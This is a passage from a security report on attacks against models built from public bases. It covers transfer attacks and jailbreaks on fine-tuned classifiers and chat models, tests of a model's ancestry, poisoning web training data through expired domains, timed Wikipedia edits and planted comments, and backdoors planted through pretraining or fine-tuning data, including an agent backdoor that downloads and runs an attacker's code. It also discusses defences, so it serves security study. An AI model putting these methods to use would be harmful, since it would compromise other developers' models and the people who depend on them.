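| Faces | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.4% |
| Flowers | 0 of 50 | 1.1% | 37.3% |

The rates are lower when fewer layers are frozen, which fits the argument, but the rows also differ in task and in how much the team allowed the pictures to change, and the flower classifier had a different architecture. Comparisons within a single task are better evidence. On traffic signs, the attack worked best when it matched representations at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and worse at earlier or later layers. On faces, it succeeded at least 88% of the time when aimed at layer 13 or later, but at most 1.2% of the time when aimed at layer 10 or earlier.

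Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary white-box attack on the public model's answers, but fewer than 0.3% of the resulting pictures fooled the private classifiers. The public model's final layer separates categories that the private task doesn't use, so an attack on its answers exploits boundaries that the private model doesn't have.

This attacker needs a picture of the person they want to impersonate. The attack in Rezaei and Liu's *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) doesn't. It exploits the usual form of the private final layer, which computes a weighted sum of the entries of T(x) for each person and then converts the sums into confidences using softmax. Suppose one entry has a weight of 0.03 for Alice and 0.01 for Bob. If a picture raises that entry to 1,000 and keeps the others at zero, the sums are 30 and 10, and softmax gives Alice a confidence of almost exactly 100%.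 At 47, about the highest value Rezaei and Liu observed for a normal face, the sums would be 1.41 and 0.47, and the confidence would be only 72%. The picture is identified as whoever has the largest weight for that entry, though the attacker doesn't know in advance who that is.

With five people enrolled, the classifier matched 87.8% of such pictures to one of them with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.6% of photographs of random strangers. A rival attack that learned from the private model's answers reached 76% and needed over a million queries. Rezaei and Liu didn't limit how odd their pictures could look, and they fed them straight to the classifier instead of holding them up to a camera. Their result therefore applies more to an unattended system that accepts image files than to a guarded door.

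Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the private task. They computed a single faint pattern from the base model and added it to every picture. They designed the pattern to disrupt the first layers, which fine-tuning changes least because they detect edges and textures that are useful for any picture. Across ten private tasks, models fine-tuned from three public models had average error rates of 72%, 78% and 95%, compared with 59%, 69% and 78% under the best earlier method for each. For one of the three public models, the rate ranged from 11% to 95% depending on the task. These figures include pictures the model would have misread without the attack.

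Wang and colleagues had found the early layers a poor place to attack, but Ban and Dong, who had a different aim, found them the best. Making one face imitate another in the early layers takes large changes to the pixels, whereas disrupting those layers takes smaller ones. Fine-tuning the whole model therefore seems to protect it much better against an error the attacker has chosen than against errors in general. The flower classifier in the table shows the same difference.

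### Language models and newer image encoders

Developers rarely freeze whole blocks of a language model in the same way, so the exact argument seldom applies. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the weakness remains after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each on five ordinary datasets of instructions, code or mathematics. They then built jailbreaks on each open model and tried them on its fine-tuned versions, which the attacker could not query.

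GCG, an established attack, succeeded 22% of the time on average with the base model's weights and 50% with the descendant's. For AutoDAN, another established attack, the averages were 37% and 60%. The team's new attack, designed for use with only the base, succeeded 63% to 89% of the time. It often beat the older attacks even when they used the descendant's weights. That shows it is a better attack, not that the base is as useful as full access, since an attacker with full access could presumably improve on it too.

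The new attack also worked against models adapted in other ways. It succeeded 66% to 85% of the time against models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, and 54% to 76% of the time after further training on human preferences. Compressing the weights to a lower precision made little difference.

These conditions probably favoured the attacker. Before each test, the team had practised on four other models it had fine-tuned from the same base. A company's privately trained model might differ more from those four than the team's own test models did. The models are also small and old by the standards of 2026, and none was a commercial service with its own filters.

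*Snare* (2026) reports almost the opposite result, that text attacks optimised on a base model had close to no effect on its LoRA-adapted version. The adapters in that study were part of a defence against such attacks, whereas Tan and colleagues used adapters trained for ordinary tasks. The two results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves the inherited weakness largely in place, and that developers have to train specifically to remove it.

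For pictures, the concern has shifted from single classifiers to CLIP, a family of public encoders that turn images and captions into lists of numbers that can be compared with each other. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) studied a weakness shared by CLIP encoders and the vision-language models that developers build on them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) used several public CLIP models to alter pictures, which then misled closed commercial models. Some of these models failed to recognise the altered picture and the original as the same even when shown them side by side. Nobody outside the companies knows whether the commercial models were built from CLIP, but that may not matter if the changes work at the level of concepts, as the paper suggests.

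### Working out the ancestry

The attacks above mostly assume that the attacker knows which public model the private one was built from. Developers often announce this, and some licences require them to. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, requires anyone who distributes a model built on it to begin the new model's name with "Llama 3". Attackers can also get hints from tutorials. Wang and colleagues noted that Google's and Microsoft's named both a default base model and the layers to freeze. A language model's tokenizer, which cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, can narrow the search because developers usually keep the base model's tokenizer. A match isn't proof, though, because unrelated models sometimes share a tokenizer.

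An attacker who doesn't know which public model was used can test candidates. Wang and colleagues did this for classifiers in which only the last layer is private. That layer computes W·T(x) + B, where T(x) is the output of the public layers for picture x, W holds the private layer's weights, and B is a list of constants. For each candidate, the team made pictures for which T(x) is close to zero, leaving only B. If the candidate is right, the classifier's scores for these pictures are nearly equal, because the constants in B are. A normal picture gives a few large scores and many small ones. The team measured this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to 1. Over seven private classifiers, the coefficient stayed below 0.06 when the candidate was right and above 0.44 when it was wrong. The test also distinguished two releases of the same Google model. It took ten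 pictures per candidate and needs the scores, so a service that returned only its top label would defeat this version. It also fails if the developer retrained more layers, but the attacker then learns that the target would be hard to attack anyway.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) compares a suspect model's answers with those of a candidate parent, because a fine-tuned model's output tends to stay close to its parent's. The test needs only queries to both models. Of the models it flagged, 90–95% were descended from the candidate (precision), and it found 80–90% of the real descendants (recall). Precision would be lower if most of the suspects were unrelated to the candidate.

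An attacker can tolerate those errors because a wrong guess only wastes some effort. An owner who accuses somebody of copying needs stronger evidence. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) obtains it from the order of the training data. Models retain late training examples better than early ones, so a descendant of the owner's model should assign higher probabilities to the later examples. An independent model's probabilities should not correlate with that order. In tests on more than 40 descendants of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the probability of such a strong correlation arising by chance was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The owner needs a record of the training order and must query the suspect model to estimate the probabilities it assigns to the examples. A second version of the test uses text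 that the suspect model produced and needs no queries.

*Stemma* (2026) requires less access to the suspect model. The tester needs only its written answers, along with the base model's raw scores for possible next words. The method assumes that the suspect's operator isn't filtering or altering answers to the test questions, which an owner can't count on when the copying was deliberate.

All but one of these tests require querying the private model, which the strict black-box setting doesn't allow, though a few dozen harmless-looking queries may be enough. An attacker who wants no contact with the model has to rely on public clues or attack several likely base models at once.

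### One base, many targets

An attack on a popular base can be reused. Rezaei and Liu pointed out that the time needed to make their pictures hardly matters, because an attacker could keep a collection for each well-known base and try it on any descendant. Tan and colleagues added that this includes descendants nobody has deployed yet. Wang and colleagues compared the problem to a flaw in a widely used software library. The comparison is apt, except that a library's maintainers can usually issue a patch, while correcting a base model doesn't change its existing descendants until their owners fine-tune again. Because one base can have many descendants, a base that somebody had deliberately tampered with would be even more dangerous.

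If companies built on a wider variety of base models, a single attack would not spread as far. In Tan and colleagues' tests, attacks built on Llama 2 13B succeeded 62% of the time on its own descendant and about 37% on average on descendants of other bases. But attacks built on several other sources often succeeded more than 60% of the time on unrelated descendants, and attacks built on Qwen 7B did better against a descendant of DeepSeek than against Qwen's own. Diversity also mostly protects the industry as a whole. A single company that switches to a less popular base may escape attacks made for the popular one, but it may have to accept a weaker model, and it gains no protection from an attacker who targets it specifically.

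### What a developer can change

Retraining more layers affects accuracy differently from task to task. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, retraining all the layers instead of only the last cut accuracy on faces from 98.6% to 75.9%, because there were too few private data to improve on a base already trained for faces. On flowers, it raised accuracy from 43.6% to 95.6%. A developer whose task differs a lot from the base's should therefore retrain the whole model for accuracy alone, and also gains some protection by doing so. A developer with a similar task and little data loses a lot of accuracy. When the team cut the face data from 90 to 50 pictures per person, retraining just two more layers lowered accuracy from 97.7% to 19.1%.

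Rezaei and Liu found that retraining more layers weakened their attack but left it effective, and they rejected such retraining as a defence. Their later survey, *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), nevertheless said that changing the inherited layers considerably was the most effective remedy. Both views can be right if ordinary retraining doesn't change those layers enough. Wang and colleagues proposed a training method that forces this change by pushing the private model's internal representations away from those of the public model. They reported that it stopped their attacks and hid which public model the private one was built from.

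Some defences don't change the inherited layers. Rezaei and Liu's pictures depend on abnormally large internal values, so a developer can reject any input that produces one. When Rezaei and Liu kept the values within a normal range to avoid such a check, the attack almost never worked, though a strict threshold would also reject some genuine faces. Replacing softmax with a classifier that models normal internal values stopped all their pictures. However, it lowered accuracy by a few points and still accepted 7% of random strangers.

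For language models, Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences against their attack, and none brought its success rate below 47%. In their own defence, the developer secretly reorders the base model's internal units and rescales some of its weights before fine-tuning, without changing its outputs. On four base models, this cut the attack's success rate from 67–89% to 18–31%, with no noticeable loss of performance on ordinary tasks.

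The reason this works so well is unclear. The rewritten base responds to every text exactly as the original does, so the protection must arise during fine-tuning. Reordering alone shouldn't provide it, because the update rule changes a weight in the same way regardless of its position. Rescaling can change how fine-tuning proceeds, but the team found that other changes to the fine-tuning settings had little effect on its attack. The result needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

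The simplest defense is to keep the name of the base model secret. This removes the easiest clue and may force an attacker to send queries that the developer can notice. It helps only modestly, though, because there are few good base models to guess from, tests can identify the right one fairly reliably, and attacks built on the wrong one often work.

Keeping the base model secret causes problems for customers and for the base's owner. If researchers find a serious flaw in a base model, the insurer can't check whether its classifier is affected unless it knows which base the supplier used. Training methods that hide a model's ancestry from attackers would also make it harder for the base's owner to prove copying. A supplier can solve most of these problems by telling customers and auditors the exact base and version in confidence. If a licence or a press release has already named the base,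 withholding the name gives no protection, and the developer should assume that attackers have a copy of the base.

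## Poisoned public training data

An attacker can try to change a base model by tampering with the public data that its developer trains it on. This works only if enough of the planted material reaches the training set and what the model learns from it survives any later training.

Researchers who study poisoning usually assume that the attacker already controls part of the training set, and then measure the damage. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an outsider would get poisoned data into the training set. They found two weaknesses in how publishers distribute large datasets: the content at a link can change after publication, and attackers can predict when a scheduled copy of a website will be made.

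### Expired links

Anyone who buys a web domain that a dataset links to can choose what later users download from it. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million web addresses of images, each with a caption. Publishers distribute lists like this because storing the images is expensive and because copyright or privacy rules may stop them from sharing copies.

Carlini and colleagues call an attack through these links split-view poisoning, because later users see different pictures from the ones the publisher saw. The attacker can buy domains whose owners have stopped paying for them. The attacker can't change the captions, which are part of the published list, but can choose domains whose pictures have useful captions.

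The attack is cheap. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, for no more than $60 a year. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of it, or at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a set of celebrity faces from 2014. Older datasets are more exposed because more of their domains have expired, but even new ones are at risk. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an attacker could have controlled 0.1% of its pictures for under $1,000, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its makers spent collecting links.

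Poisoning a tiny share of a dataset can be enough to control how a model classifies a chosen picture. Researchers replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025% of the total, and trained a CLIP model on the result. In 60% of attempts, the model put a chosen picture into the wrong category they had picked for it. A similar attack, also with 1,000 pictures, made a safety filter for image generators mark a chosen picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time. Both attacks left the captions unchanged.

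An attacker who buys a dataset's expired domains can reach only the people who download the dataset afterward. To count these downloads, the team bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests for pictures without serving any. Over six months, it counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an underestimate, because the team counted a download only if all its requests came from a single internet address.

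The team also looked for signs that anyone had already carried out the attack. In Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset for which the team had the original pictures, one domain had changed both its owner and its pictures, but the new owner was a domain speculator who returned an advertisement for every request. In LAION-400M, more than 170 million pictures had changed since the dataset's release. The team checked a few thousand of the domains hosting them, including the 700 with the most changes, and none looked malicious. This check would have missed a small attack on a domain outside the sample.

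### Edits timed for a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live pages, so developers who want it in their training data use the full copies, or snapshots, that it publishes twice a month. Almost anyone can vandalise an article, but other editors usually undo the damage within minutes, so an edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in a snapshot. An attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article can make the edit just beforehand. Even if editors soon remove it from the live page, it stays in that snapshot permanently. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

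The timing is predictable because the program goes through the articles in a fixed order and at nearly the same speed each time. Suppose the previous snapshot started at time s₀ and reached article i at time sᵢ. If the new one starts at t₀, it will reach the article at about

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (sᵢ − s₀)

Wikipedia publishes the starting times of its snapshots. Comparing the last snapshot with an article's edit history shows roughly when the snapshot reached that article, since it contains only the edits made before then. Most of the team's predictions of when a snapshot would reach an article were correct to within about 30 minutes.

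For ethical reasons, the team made no edits. Instead, it combined its timing errors with 18 months of records of how quickly editors undo changes. About a third of the undone changes had stayed up for more than an hour. The team estimated that if an attacker edited every article in the English Wikipedia once, at the best predicted moment, 6.5% of the edits would end up in the snapshot. Wikipedia would block anyone who tried this, so the figure is better read as the chance that one well-timed edit succeeds than as the share of Wikipedia an attacker could poison. An attacker targeting a single article could also try again after each reversal.

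For other languages, the estimates ran from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller Wikipedias take less time to copy, which makes the timing easier to predict. Developers of models for those languages also tend to rely more on Wikipedia, because less other text is available.

### Comments on other people's websites

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training corpus. Nearly all the rest come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) asked whether an attacker could get text into the Common Crawl portion by automatically posting comments on ordinary websites. They replaced real comments with planted ones in their own copy of archived pages, without changing any live sites, and then put the pages through the steps that turn a crawl into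 Dolma 3.

Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

The last factor combines several filters. Of the pages that reached each stage, 28.8% passed rules on features such as length and repetition, 40.4% passed a check that they were in English, and 47.1% passed a classifier that scores quality. The overall result of 0.13% of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. At this rate, an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the corpus would have to try to poison about 190,000 randomly chosen pages.

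An attacker can skip pages that have no comments, which reduces the number to about 6,300 if the sites accept every comment and the crawler visits every page, but neither condition is realistic. In a separate count, Graf and colleagues found that only 23% of the pages with comment systems let people post without an account, and their method can't detect spam protection that runs on a site's server. If an attacker could post only on those pages, the inclusion rate would fall from 0.13% to about 0.03%.

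Placing an advertisement on someone else's site does not work as a way to get text into crawled training data. Graf and colleagues found no advertiser's text in more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. A browser fetches the advertisement separately after it loads the page, and usually keeps it in a sealed frame, so the advertisement never becomes part of the text that a crawler saves.

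Propaganda campaigns already post on this scale to influence human readers, and people have accused propaganda sites of planting claims in chatbots as well. A chatbot repeating a site's claim is weak evidence of poisoning, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and may have read the page then. A tester would at least have to switch off search and ask again. Even without search, a model might repeat a false claim because its training data included text by people who believed it.

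### How many documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data, often 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so at a fixed percentage, an attacker needs more poisoned text as models grow. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (the words and word fragments a language model processes), 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

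In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the percentage of poisoned training data matters. They trained language models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, on about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount, making eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each version three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

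Each poisoned document taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. To measure success, the team used perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. If a model gives probability pₖ to the k-th of n tokens, the perplexity of the text is

exp( −(1/n) Σₖ log pₖ )

A model that gave every token a probability of 1/20 would have a perplexity of 20. The team counted an attack as successful if adding the trigger raised the perplexity of the output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, and with 100 the attack failed. The team didn't test any number in between, so the minimum needed could be anywhere from just over 100 to 250.

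The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 in total. They made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data when it was trained on the standard amount of text, and 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion tokens. The largest model had over 20 times as much clean text to dilute the poison, but this had no visible effect on the attack.

A plausible explanation is that clean documents don't contain the trigger, so training on them does little to change what the model has learned to output after it. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean data.

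Poisoning therefore gets no harder as training sets grow, and it may get easier, because a larger set includes more pages that an attacker could alter. Graf and colleagues combine the 250-document result with the estimate for web comments to calculate how many pages an attacker would need, but nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough. Their planted comments averaged 37.5 words, perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 12,500 tokens instead of 420,000.

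Gibberish is also easy to teach. It makes a model useless whenever the trigger appears, but an attacker who wants a specific behavior has to teach the model more. Souly and colleagues therefore tried a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from a checkpoint its developers had saved halfway through. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on only clean data gradually weakened the backdoor, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in.

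### Poisoned fine-tuning data

Fewer people can add to fine-tuning data than to web pages, but developers often buy examples from outside contractors, and an attacker could get a job with one. Souly and colleagues point out that researchers have studied how practical this is much less than how practical it is to alter public web pages.

They tested what such an attacker could achieve by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and it made little difference. They summarised the results with a fitted curve, where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples:

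success rate ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

According to this curve, a success rate of 50% takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Other curves would fit the same points, so the exact numbers are unreliable, but the raw results also show that dataset size has little effect. GPT-3.5-Turbo, which the team fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to learn the switch to German with a success rate above 80%, again for datasets of 1,000 to 100,000.

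The poisoned Llama models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, so they would have passed an ordinary safety test. At the insurer, a contractor who sorted a few hundred of the 20,000 old letters would handle more than enough examples for an attack of this size. But the experiments were on chat models, and a classifier with four outputs might need more or fewer poisoned examples.

The order of the examples matters more than the amount of clean data. Attacks worked best when the poisoned examples were spread throughout training. Placing them at the beginning mostly failed, because the clean examples that followed erased the backdoor. Placing them at the end worked with about 100 or more poisoned examples. But it failed when the team shrank the training steps over time, as developers commonly do, because the last examples then had little influence. Developers normally shuffle their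 data, so an attacker who can't control the order can still expect the poisoned examples to be spread throughout training.

### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Before release, a pretrained model usually goes through post-training, which teaches it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and use tools. Souly and colleagues say they did not demonstrate an attack that lasts through realistic post-training. In a simplified test, they fine-tuned their poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 German questions with English answers, and the switch to German almost disappeared. For the fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo, 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%.

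These examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. Safety training also trains directly against a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, because its examples pair such requests with refusals. It wouldn't train directly against a behaviour that the developer hasn't thought of.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested the whole process. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on about 100 billion tokens of filtered web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then used clean post-training to turn each model into an agent that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. This post-training had three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and a program rewards correct results. The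 poison was meant to make the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's code, which the attacker could change at any time without touching the model again.

The team compared two triggers. One is a string that never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to put it somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other is a type of file path that occurs naturally on a particular organisation's computers, so the victim supplies the trigger without knowing it. The table gives the success rates after all the post-training, averaged over three runs.

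| Model size | Trigger | At least one success in 32 tries | Single try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary path | 92.7% | 50.9% |

Hu and colleagues emphasise the figures for 32 tries, arguing that a released agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. This is reasonable for the ordinary path, which may turn up in a victim's work every day. An attacker who uses the rare string has to get it in front of the agent each time, so the single-try figure is more informative for that trigger. The successes also cluster on a small share of tasks. If every try on every task had a 1.8% chance of success, 32 tries would succeed at least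 once on 44% of tasks, but the measured figure was 10.5%.

The finished poisoned agents never issued the planted command on a standard set of clean command-line tasks. Models trained without poisoned data never issued it, even when the trigger was present. After pretraining, the poisoned models scored within one point of clean ones on general tests of ability, so these tests did not reveal the poisoning.

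Poisoned documents that stated the planted rule in ordinary prose worked much better than those that imitated conversations in which an agent followed it. With the ordinary path and the largest model, the imitations reached only 3.2% in 32 tries. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns the rule from prose as a fact, which it can apply in any format, while the imitations teach a habit that later conversations overwrite. The effectiveness of prose makes defense harder, because a filter can find imitated conversations more easily than ordinary prose.

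### Comparing the amounts

In this experiment, a rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, mostly in single runs.

| Experiment | Poisoned documents | Poisoned tokens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Souly and colleagues, 13 billion weights, gibberish | 250 | 420,000 | Worked, before any post-training |
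| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, rare string | About 500,000 | 100 million | 10.5% in 32 tries |
| Same model and trigger | 50,000 | 10 million | 0.8% in 32 tries |
| Same model and trigger | 2,500 | 500,000 | 1.4% in 32 tries |
| Hu and colleagues, 4 billion weights, ordinary path | 250 | 50,000 | 0% in 32 tries |

With about as many poisoned tokens as Souly and colleagues used, the rare string triggered the command within 32 tries on 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.07% of single tries. With 250 documents, the agents never issued the command for either trigger at any model size tested. This is compatible with the earlier result, because the planted behaviour was more complicated, the models went through full post-training, and the documents were only about 200 tokens long instead of 1,680. But it shows that 250 documents are not always enough to plant a backdoor.

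The small-dose results are too noisy to give a reliable estimate of the minimum effective dose. The 4-billion-weight model did slightly better with 2,500 documents than with 50,000, which Hu and colleagues attribute to chance. A 1.7-billion-weight model trained on 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with 50,000 documents, far above the 4.0% average for models of that size trained on a larger corpus with ten times as much poison. Even at the full dose, success rates ranged from 24% to 84% across the three runs of the 1.7-billion-weight model with the ordinary path.

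Hu and colleagues found that success rose with model size in every comparison at the full dose, and they expect much larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found the opposite pattern in a different kind of attack. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% poison, the smallest model's preference for the favoured company rose by 18.6 percentage points after pretraining, and 7.4 points remained after fine-tuning on clean conversations. For the largest model, the gains were 19.0 and 2.6 points.

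The two studies differ in many ways, so both trends could hold, each in its own setting. One likely reason the trends differ is that a general preference affects ordinary conversations, so clean fine-tuning can shift it, whereas clean examples rarely contain a backdoor's trigger. Hu and colleagues also gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, while Graf and colleagues gave larger models more. We can't infer much from either trend about a commercial model hundreds of times larger, whose developer may also add a late stage of training on carefully chosen text.

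These findings have little independent confirmation so far. Nicholas Carlini is an author of the studies on web-scale datasets, on the near-constant number and on agents, though other researchers worked on two of them. That is no reason to doubt the measurements, but the main outside check, by Graf and colleagues, found the weakest effects after post-training.

### Checking that the data are unchanged

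Split-view poisoning has a straightforward technical remedy. When the publisher collects a picture, it computes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the file changes, and publishes the hash next to the link. A downloader then hashes the picture it receives and discards the picture if the two hashes don't match.

Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem, and six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions 3M, now come with hashes of the pictures. The team also added a hash-checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. But three datasets released after the first version of the paper, including Falcon RefinedWeb, came without hashes.

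Published hashes protect a dataset only if people check them. FaceScrub and PubFig, another old set of faces, already had hashes, but the team found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them. LAION's earlier release of its largest dataset included hashes of the web address and the caption, but these stay the same when somebody replaces the picture.

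Strict checking also throws away a lot of good data. Of the 3.3 million original pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its images. A developer who requires a match loses 62% of the pictures still online, and may be tempted to turn the check off.

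A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes only slightly, would keep more of the pictures. But an attacker can adjust a harmful picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, much as they would construct an adversarial example. And no hash helps if the picture was already poisoned when the publisher first collected it.

### Making snapshots harder to time

Wikipedia could copy articles into its snapshots in a random order, so that an attacker wouldn't know when to edit them. English Wikipedia editors take an average of 2.5 hours to undo vandalism. If the copying were spread randomly over 24 hours, a single malicious edit would be live for only about a tenth of that time, and Carlini and colleagues estimate that roughly 90% of articles would be safe from such an edit. An attacker with many accounts could, however, keep restoring the edit.

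Alternatively, Wikipedia could copy each article, wait a day, and apply any corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime before publishing the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculate that lengthening the wait from five minutes to a day would let editors catch 90% of bad edits instead of 50%. The delay would protect neglected articles and languages with few editors less well, and it would not stop edits that look correct to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness in the snapshots, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to them.

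Common Crawl can't use either remedy because it has no editors to correct the pages it archives and no trusted originals to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a claim or a caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites, so an attacker would have to alter more sites, but they leave the details to future work.

### Filtering the text

Developers already filter web text heavily, mainly to remove spam and other low-quality text. These filters remove most planted comments along with most genuine ones. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments, a difference the team did not consider significant. The filters assess whole pages, so a short comment has little effect on whether a long page passes.

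Deduplication, which removes repeated documents, also missed all of the planted comments, because two different articles with the same comment underneath are still different documents. A tool that compared paragraphs instead of whole pages would catch exact copies, but an attacker could use a language model to word each comment differently.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removes almost all artificial poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and a trigger meant to unlock harmful answers survived in 6.7%. But a false claim that one company is better than another survived in 65.3%, because a good paraphrase preserves a claim's meaning.

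This suggests that rewriting would also remove many rare-string triggers of the kind Hu and colleagues used. The ordinary paths they also used look like normal technical text and might survive rewriting more often, but nobody has tested this. Hu and colleagues added their poisoned documents to a corpus that its makers had already filtered, so their results also don't show how many of those documents would have reached the corpus from the open web.

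If a small number of poisoned documents is enough for an attack, a filter would have to be very thorough to stop it. Suppose an attacker gets 10,000 documents into a crawl and needs 250 of them in the final training set. The filter has to catch more than 97.5% of them, or more than 99.75% if the attacker plants 100,000. Web text is plentiful, so a developer can tolerate losing some innocent pages, but can't discard everything that resembles ordinary prose.

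It may be more practical to sort text by where it came from. Graf and colleagues propose separating comments from the main text of a page, then removing them or filtering them more strictly. They also suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and comparing copies of a page from different dates to find text that visitors added. Website owners can help by requiring accounts and limiting how fast people can post. Removing comments would block the route that Graf and colleagues measured, and little would be lost from news sites and blogs. Much more would be lost from discussion forums, where strangers write the whole page. Removing comments also wouldn't stop an attacker who owns the website.

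## Backdoors in published model weights

An attacker who publishes their own base model controls all of its training. They can use as much poisoned text as they like, without having to get it past anyone else's filters, and can test the backdoor before release. But they lose control after release, because the people who download the model will fine-tune it on data the attacker never sees.

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced the attack in this form in *BadNets* (2017). They tested it on traffic signs in two cases, one where users pay an outside firm to train a model and one where users download a finished model and adapt it.

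### The street-sign experiment

The team started with 8,612 photographs of American traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. It copied some of the training photographs, added a sticker about the size of a Post-it note to the sign in each copy, and labelled the altered stop signs as speed limits. It then trained a sign detector on the clean and altered photographs. The table compares a clean detector with three backdoored ones, each trained with a different sticker.

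| Detector | Average accuracy on clean signs | Stop signs with the sticker that it read as speed limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 90.0% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A customer who tested these detectors only on clean photographs would have little reason to reject any of them. The team also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near its office and photographed it. The detector identified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

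The team then adapted a backdoored detector for American signs to recognize five categories of Swedish signs. They froze the early layers and trained the later ones from scratch on clean Swedish photographs. The adapted detector classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly, slightly more than the 72.7% for a detector adapted from a clean model. When the signs had the sticker, its accuracy fell by 13 points to 61.6%, compared with a drop of 2.5 points for the other detector.

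The backdoor therefore survived but was much weaker. By comparison, an American detector that the team had trained to misread any sign with a sticker read only 1.3% of those signs correctly.

An attacker can strengthen the backdoor's effect before releasing the model. Gu and colleagues found three groups of units in the last of the early layers that responded only to the sticker, and multiplied the weights leading into them. When they multiplied by 20, the Swedish detector's accuracy was 45.1% with the sticker and 68.3% without it. The 45.1% is 25 points below the clean detector's accuracy on the same signs, which is probably the source of the 25% in the paper's abstract. When they multiplied by 100, accuracy fell to 30.8% with the sticker, but also to 59.4% without it, which a careful user might notice.

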